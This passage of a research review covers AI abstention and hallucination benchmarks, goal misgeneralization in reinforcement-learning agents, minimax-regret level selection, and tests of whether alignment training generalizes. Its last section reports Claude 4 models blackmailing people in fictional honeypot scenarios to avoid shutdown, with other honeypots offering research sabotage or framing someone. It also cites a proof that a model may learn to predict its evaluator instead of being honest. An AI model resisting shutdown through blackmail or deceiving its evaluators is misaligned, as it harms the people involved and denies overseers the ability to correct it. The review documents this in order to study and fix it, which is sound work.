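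For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that knew things Llama 2 didn't. On unfamiliar topics this reward model greatly overestimated the scores. The average share of true facts in the finished models' responses was:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
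| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model, so it didn't gain accuracy by leaving out true information. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and an owner named Jimmy. The conservative version mentioned puppets but wrongly described the show as a series of short films.

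The comparison has a confound. The conservative reward model was trained on text from Llama 2, the same model whose text it then scored, whereas the standard one was trained on text from another model. Some of the improvement may come from the closer match between the training text and the scored text.

### Detection moves into training

The relabeled TriviaQA model answers users' questions without running a detector, but its developers still needed detection during training. They used an unfamiliarity score to decide which examples to relabel, and the random control shows that the method fails without one.

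Detection is easier before deployment because the developers know the correct answers and can count how many of the model's 12 attempts at a question were wrong. A detector used at deployment has no correct answer to compare against. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach the model to recognize the questions it tends to get wrong without access to the answers.

This training is less flexible than using a detector. Its labels describe what one version of a model knew when it was tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note this dependence on the version in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, and also describe the sampling step as resource-intensive. Operators can change a deployed detector's threshold in a moment, but to change a trained-in cutoff they would have to relabel the data and train again.

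Reinforcement learning removes the separate labeling step, but it still requires measuring how often the model answers correctly. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses to each question and computes the share of attempted answers that are correct, $\hat{p} = n_c/(n_c + n_w)$. It then adds a term proportional to $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the training signal for abstaining, so the model learns to abstain when most of its attempts are wrong. This term is an unfamiliarity score that is updated throughout training, and computing it still requires known answers.

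### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most training and testing gives the model no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with any chance of being right is better than a blank on such an exam. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

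Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. Answering then pays only when the probability of being correct is above $t$:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > t$$

A target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 60% means 1.5 points, the same ratio of penalty to reward as Kang and colleagues' −3 and +2.

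Telling a model that errors will be penalized may do little if its training didn't include such a penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when abstaining was mathematically the better choice, and made errors more than 10% of the time. They rarely abstained on school math problems even with an error penalty of 100. But training a small model with error penalties on logic puzzles taught it to abstain selectively.

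Putting the penalty into training can teach a model to abstain on everything, a problem that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes. The paper uses a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so attempting a task has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is above $c$. Adding 3 to Kang and colleagues' rewards and dividing by 5 gives this scheme with $c = 0.6$. With standard RL methods, a small model trained on math at $c = 0.4$ ended up abstaining on every training problem.

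A weak model fails at most problems early in training, so abstaining earns more on average than trying. Once it nearly always abstains, it almost never produces a success for training to reinforce, and the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on other outcomes. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

$$(1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1 - p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The first logarithm falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so the pressure to solve problems never disappears. The same small model then reached 21% success while abstaining 58% of the time.

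On AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, a larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, its success rate fell from about 21% to 18%, and it abstained on about 73% of problems at the most cautious setting. On net, it lost only about one correct answer for every 24 abstentions. That is a very favorable trade, though it comes from a test where the model fails most of the time.

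Caution doesn't always lower a model's success rate. In the game Minesweeper, rewarding the model for avoiding mines even when it didn't finish the board cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward led the model to positions from which it was easier to win.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A question can also lack an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question may lack necessary information, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, have an answer that changed after training, or have no known answer.

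Of the 20 models tested, all now old, the best declined nearly all questions with no known answer, but abstention recall was close to zero on a dataset of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, so over-refusal was not the main problem.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on math and science questions. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. In these cases the models had at least part of the information they needed, so training the final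 response could help without a better detector. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without significantly reducing precision.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. The usual method scores how uncertain a model is about its answer, but in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones required a different signal. For example, a model could be quite sure what most people would say to a question with a false premise. Unfamiliarity labels based on a model's wrong answers are therefore a poor guide to which questions it should decline as unanswerable.

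The problem persists in later tests. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models answered multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and could choose to abstain. Whether a correct option was available had little effect on how often a model abstained. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. With it present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models, and all of those abstentions were over-refusals.

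Milder expressions of doubt are also unreliable. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of just 0.56.

Agents, which act as well as answer, have similar trouble. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, where the right choice was to act on one and abstain on the other. The best score on the pairs was 59.5%, and models did better at acting than at abstaining by an average of 21 percentage points. The top scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes that prompting agents to quit when uncertain can help.

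### Transfer to new kinds of question

Pan and colleagues came close to directly testing whether training a model to admit gaps in its knowledge also teaches it to decline questions with a false premise or incomplete math problems. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models on 656 factual questions, all of which had answers, and tested them on Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark.

The trained version of Llama 3.1 declined every question in Pan and colleagues' dataset of questions with no known answer, but only 46.7% of questions with false premises. They report no results for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much the training added. It may not have added much, since five ways of training Llama all produced recall between 45.6% and 47.0% on false premises. Most of the same methods gave about 90% when applied to Qwen3, an Alibaba model, so the starting model mattered far more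 than the method. About 28% of Qwen3's abstentions on the false-premise dataset were over-refusals.

Pan and colleagues also tested three commercial models from late 2025. Each cell in the table gives recall and then precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), both in percent.

| Reason to abstain | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
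| No known answer | 100 / 92 | 100 / 89 | 96 / 92 | 83 / 86 |
| Unclear intent | 96 / 80 | 100 / 79 | 84 / 88 | 96 / 98 |
| Outdated knowledge | 71 / 66 | 73 / 77 | 36 / 77 | 20 / 100 |
| Missing context | 57 / 100 | 62 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 62 / 100 |
| False premise | 52 / 90 | 56 / 83 | 59 / 74 | 67 / 88 |
| Subjective question | 93 / 93 | 86 / 100 | 93 / 93 | 100 / 100 |

No model does well in every category, and the small trained model is strong and weak in roughly the same ones as the much larger models. A single small Llama model judged the responses during both training and testing, so some of the trained model's score may reflect that judge's biases.

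Arora and colleagues trained a model on math alone and tested it on the same benchmark. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as they instructed it to be more careful. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. They describe this as a hint of generalization, which seems about right. But on a dataset with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that always abstained would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. So we can't tell from F1 alone whether the careful model learned to recognize unanswerable questions or mostly learned to answer less.

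*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning transfers poorly between subject areas, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one open model through its stages of fine-tuning and found that abstention improved for most kinds of question but worsened for those with missing context. They suggest that the training data contained few such questions. This fits the blind guess hypothesis, in which the model's default response depends on the fine-tuning examples.

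### Training the decision or filtering the answers

The alternative to trained abstention is to let the model answer everything and have a separate score decide which answers to show. A fair comparison has to hold the share of questions answered, or coverage, fixed, because any method makes fewer errors if it answers less. Zhang and colleagues did this for factual questions and split the resulting error rate into parts:

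$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $c$ is the coverage and $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld answers that were wrong to begin with. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 50 answers, 35 of them wrong, then $r = 0.8 - 0 - 0.7 = 10\%$, or five errors in the 50 answers shown.

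TruthRL, a leading RL method for abstention, was compared with scores applied to the untrained model. The best score measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Of the answers withheld using this score, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL, so about one in six answers withheld by either method was correct. TruthRL had a lower error rate only because its training had also improved the model's answers.

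Zhang and colleagues trained each model only for accuracy and then filtered its answers with a small classifier that reads its internal activations. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this system's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage came from one reasoning model, and on the other two models the filtered system was 0.3 points worse.

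The filter was also easier to adjust. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different abstention rewards, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Arora and colleagues trained one model to follow instructions that set five levels of caution, so its caution can be changed without retraining. A filter's score threshold, however, can be set to any value and doesn't rely on the model following an instruction.

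The advantages of filters and of trained abstention can both shrink when the questions change. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained both kinds of system on TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B. Their trained filter had higher coverage than a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence (30.9% against 20.2%) and a lower error rate among the answers shown (14.5% against 23.0%), but it withheld at least two fifths of the correct answers available to it. The variants trained with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains, though they were trained on only 504 questions.

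Terven and colleagues then tested their systems, unchanged, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Their scoring rule penalizes wrong answers more heavily as the required confidence rises, and a system that never answers gets zero. The trained filter averaged −0.012 and the best RL variant −0.023, so both would have scored higher by never answering.

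## How much training variety makes an agent pursue the intended goal

If an agent should keep working toward its goal in a new situation instead of abstaining, it must have learned the intended goal, and good results in training don't prove that it did.

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many randomly generated levels. Only the coin gave a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

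This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent learned to reach the right-hand end instead of the coin. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that acts incompetently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and incurred little penalty.

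Counting coins can hide a failure to learn the intended goal, because an agent can get the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have done 3.6 percentage points better just because it was better at avoiding hazards.

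### Early results with more varied levels

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that randomizing more levels reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and spread the coins over the last fifth of the level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level, which is encouraging because it had never seen one in the first four fifths. But the variation was very common in training. The coins lay at intervals of a tenth of the level's length, so about two thirds of the training levels had a coin short of the end.

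Results in mazes were less hopeful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. These agents still used location as a stand-in for the cheese unless the region was quite large.

Designers may also guess the wrong stand-in. The CoinRun agent could have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had thus produced two different stand-ins for the coin.

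Sometimes training lacks variety in the situations an agent meets during an episode, rather than in the layout. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then experienced a world without monsters.

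### When average performance hides the wrong goal

Some training levels reveal whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyzed how common these levels must be for the agent to learn that goal, and proposed a training objective under which their rarity matters less.

Let $\theta$ be a level, such as one particular maze with its walls, starting point and cheese. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward it can expect in that level under the intended goal $R$, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let $\tilde{R}$ be the stand-in goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the stand-in is also best for the intended goal:

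$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A training level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the stand-in goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the stand-in is to reach the corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Training in a non-distinguishing level never penalizes a policy by more than $C$ for pursuing the stand-in as well as possible.

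Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$. In practice it stops somewhere short of the maximum. Suppose it can return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The first theorem is that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy is optimal for the stand-in goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

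$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

Suppose distinguishing levels make up 0.5% of training, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses nothing in the other 99.5% of levels. Even if it earns nothing in the distinguishing ones, its average falls by at most 0.005, so it meets the stopping condition. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average return in deployment is more than 0.76 below the best possible.

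If the policy lost exactly 0.8 in each distinguishing level, its average would fall outside the tolerance only if those levels made up more than 1.25% of training. Training closer to the optimum would also rule out the policy, but it would have to get closer still as those levels became rarer.

The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

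### Judging a policy by its worst levels

The alternative uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in a level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Instead of maximizing the average return, training looks for the policy whose expected regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the distribution of levels:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

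This objective is minimax expected regret. A policy that ignores the cheese can no longer achieve low regret just because the mazes that expose it are rare, since the adversary can choose those mazes every time. In the example, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds 0.8, far above a tolerance of 0.01.

The second theorem guarantees that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also satisfies

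$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every deployment distribution over the same set of possible levels. The proof is short. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and therefore on any other.

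This guarantee follows almost directly from the objective. Getting within 0.01 of optimal on the worst levels is much harder than doing so on average, and the theorem doesn't show that training can do it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible shift must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum. So designers who want that much robustness need this objective or something equivalent.

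The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but going left earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and going right does the reverse. The agent's best strategy against an adversary is to choose at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. A policy can then perform 0.5 below optimal in other levels, where it can see everything relevant, and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. The general bound adds a term for this gap, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement of the objective that could address it.

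Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret doesn't work, because the adversary can pick levels that are impossible to win. When the researchers tried this, in most settings about 80% of the selected mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner mazes. The agents learned little, even in ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an impossible level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

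### How regret-seeking selection works

No training method searches all possible levels for the worst ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the search by keeping a store of 4,096 levels.

The simpler method, prioritized level replay, alternates between two steps. In one, it draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current agent on them without training it, estimates its regret, and stores the levels where regret is highest. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. Once the agent does well in a level, its regret on that level falls and other levels replace it in the store.

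A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is somewhere else. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere therefore accumulate in the store, and the mouse trains on them far more often than it would by chance. This happens even if the designers don't know that the mouse is seeking the corner instead of the cheese.

The second method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited levels with high regret. It can therefore turn one rare level into many similar ones.

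Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, which was the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, and an ideal one, which was the true maximum, computed by solving the maze.

### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three games on a 13-by-13 grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

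| Game | Intended goal | Stand-in goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that did well in non-distinguishing levels but pursued the stand-in goal in distinguishing ones. A 2% share, which had helped so much in CoinRun, would have been too small in two of the three games.

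Regret-seeking selection usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with less. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was highly robust in all three games at every nonzero share, down to one level in 100,000. At 0%, the methods had no distinguishing levels to select, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL learned the intended goal even from 0%.

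Training for longer was a poor substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, it gradually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, as the first theorem would suggest, since longer training gets closer to the optimum. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-seeking methods. However, the regret-seeking methods roughly doubled the time per run because they also run the agent on levels they don't train on.

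The percentages in the table depend on details unrelated to the goals. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish easier to learn. When the researchers encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. A designer therefore can't use the 1% and 10% figures to determine how much variety another task needs. The advantage of selecting levels by regret, however, changed little with the number of copies.

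The researchers tested agents in one fixed maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents reached it in nearly every position but failed at particular squares. An average score would largely hide these failures.

### Where the selection goes wrong

In Keys and Chests, each chest takes one key to open. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a good strategy in training, when they were scarce.

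Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three keys and ten chests in non-distinguishing levels, and ten keys and three chests in distinguishing ones. ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than ordinary training in this setup. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best recorded return was far below the true maximum.

Suppose the agent has never opened more than one chest in such a level and now opens one on average. Ignoring the discount for time, its true regret is 2, because it could have opened three, but the estimate is 0. In a level with many chests, suppose it once opened three and now averages 2.5, so the estimate is 0.5. Selection then favors the second level, where the agent can learn little about the stand-in. ACCEL's edits made this worse by producing more of the wrongly chosen levels. The method worked when it used the ideal estimate.

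This is a serious limitation for harder tasks. A program can compute the best possible performance in a small maze, but nobody can compute it for a household robot. Regret estimates will probably be least reliable in situations where the agent has never succeeded, and these may include the most important ones.

### Levels that designers can't build or score

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the approach assumes designers can generate distinguishing levels before deployment and that the reward is correct in those levels.

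A simulator or a model that generates environments can help designers train an agent on situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, because they need only define a wide enough space of situations, not list the ones that distinguish the goals. But the space must include the feature that will change after training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that learned to book restaurants instead of learning where its user preferred to meet. Varying the details of past dinners would not have added a pandemic to its training. When none of the available training levels distinguish the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.

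The second assumption fails in the vase example from the start of the comparison. A simulator can easily put a vase on the counter, but regret depends on the reward that someone assigns to breaking it. If that reward is 0, breaking the vase adds no regret, so the adversary would not treat it as a failure.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on the feedback of a fallible evaluator may learn to predict the evaluator's judgments instead of being honest, even if every judgment during training was correct. These two goals lead to different behavior only when the evaluator is mistaken. If designers added such cases to training and the same evaluator supplied the reward, the reward would favor predicting the evaluator's judgments over being honest. More variety helps here only if the designers have a better source of judgments for the added cases.

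Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent to get the coin without using rewards from the new levels. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, collected unlabeled images from 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins. It compared these with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at an image representing each goal and chose the intended one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

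Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun problem. That claim is too strong, because the better agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, though some of those misses may have come from hazards rather than the wrong goal. The more useful result is that the method needed little human input once it had found the right pair of candidates. However, it still required levels with moved coins before deployment, and the intended goal may not be among the candidates in a richer environment.

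### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The first theorem does not determine which of several possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from an agent's training history.

The researchers trained agents to reach a colored shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, each with a different object as the goal. Another 96 had a second stage with a red or black goal, making 108 agents for the main analysis. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a color and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

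Nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its favorite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a distractor, a second object that carried no reward. The agents' preferences on unfamiliar inputs were therefore mostly consistent, whether or not a designer would want them.

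After a second training stage with a different goal, agents still valued the first goal's color and shape. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could noticeably change the agents' final preferences.

If the second-stage mazes contain only the new object, an agent that pursues both objects acts exactly like one that pursues only the new one. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, those mazes are non-distinguishing, so training in them doesn't penalize the agent for keeping the old goal, which would explain why that goal persists.

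### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. It describes an object by a list of features, $\phi$, with a 1 for its color and another for its shape. It represents the agent by ten numbers, $w$, and calculates the value of an object as $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ represents how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ until the value of the current goal approaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$. A second stage of training starts from the first stage's final $w$.

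If $w$ starts at zero, training on a goal $\phi_g$ gives any other object $\phi'$ the value

$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^T\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^T\phi_g}$$

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the goal, as the network learns it. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, the goal gets a value of 1.43. After training on a red cross, a blue cross gets 0.90 and a red plus 0.42, so an agent that chooses one of them should pick the blue cross about 62% of the time. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond gets 0.60 and a red plus 1.04, so the agent should pick the red plus about 61% of the time. Likewise, the real agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses, and the one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects.

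Shape usually had more influence than color, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A rule such as "networks prefer shape" would have failed there, so the prediction has to account for the particular features.

The same formulas show how a learned value can persist. If the agent trained on red crosses is then trained on black rings, the value of a red cross falls only from 1.43 to 1.29, while the value of a black ring rises to 1.43. Adding a red cross as a distractor in the second stage would supply the missing situation that distinguishes the new goal from the old one. In the model, training then lowers the value of the distractor's features as well as raising the value of the goal's.

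The model used 57 fitted parameters across all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79.0% when the comparison excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the second measure, a version that used only the last training stage scored 71.7%, while a version that left out the order of the stages scored 78.6%, almost as high as the full model. The order of the stages therefore explained little of the overall variation, although its effects were real.

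The researchers measured these accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the model, but the model's error was only slightly higher on held-out agents. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, and its error was about half that of uniform guessing.

### What prediction adds for designers

A designer who wants to specify behavior in advance can use a prediction like this to see where variety is needed. If it indicates that training on red crosses will produce an agent that pursues crosses, but the designer wants one that pursues red objects, the designer can train on red objects of several shapes or add crosses of other colors as distractors. The designer can also compare several training sequences before running any of them. By contrast, regret-seeking selection finds revealing levels only while the agent trains,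 and only among levels it can generate.

But the prediction doesn't determine which goal is the intended one, and it covers only the features the designer has listed. Brown and Young's model includes colors and shapes but not locations, so it couldn't have predicted an agent that runs to the right. Fitting the model also required training many agents in the same kind of maze, which would take a lot of compute for large systems. Multi-stage training of language models motivated the work, but the experiments used only one small network design and one training algorithm.

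Each agent also came from a single training run, so nobody can tell how many of the model's errors are due to chance. If many are, a designer would have to test the finished agent even with a perfect model of the training sequence.

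## Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

The maze agents could learn only a few goals, and the researchers had a complete list of them. Developers of language models try to teach something much broader through alignment training, which is further training meant to make a model honest, harmless and willing to accept human oversight. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalization "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment".

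Anthropic, which develops Claude, relies heavily on teaching principles. It wrote a "constitution" that describes how Claude should act and why. Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that the company is betting a model trained to reason about values will be safer in unanticipated situations than one that only follows guardrails. The most detailed evidence on whether this is true comes from Anthropic's own researchers.

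### Near copies of a test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix an already known problem, which was that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model had the goal of serving American interests and read emails revealing that a man named Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it tempts the model to do something wrong. Two other honeypots gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

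The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the three honeypot tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehavior on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

To change how the model explained itself, the researchers then gave it extra instructions while it generated the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the model still refused the bait but discussed its ethical obligations more often. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, or 1% with almost three times as much data.

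The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model takes no action itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests that measures with large effects should still need human approval.

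| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Misbehavior on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models look equally good when judged only on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall in that audit, while training on near copies did not reduce misbehavior on the audit's held-out measures. A developer who trains on near copies of a test can therefore make the test useless as a warning sign without fixing most of the underlying problem.

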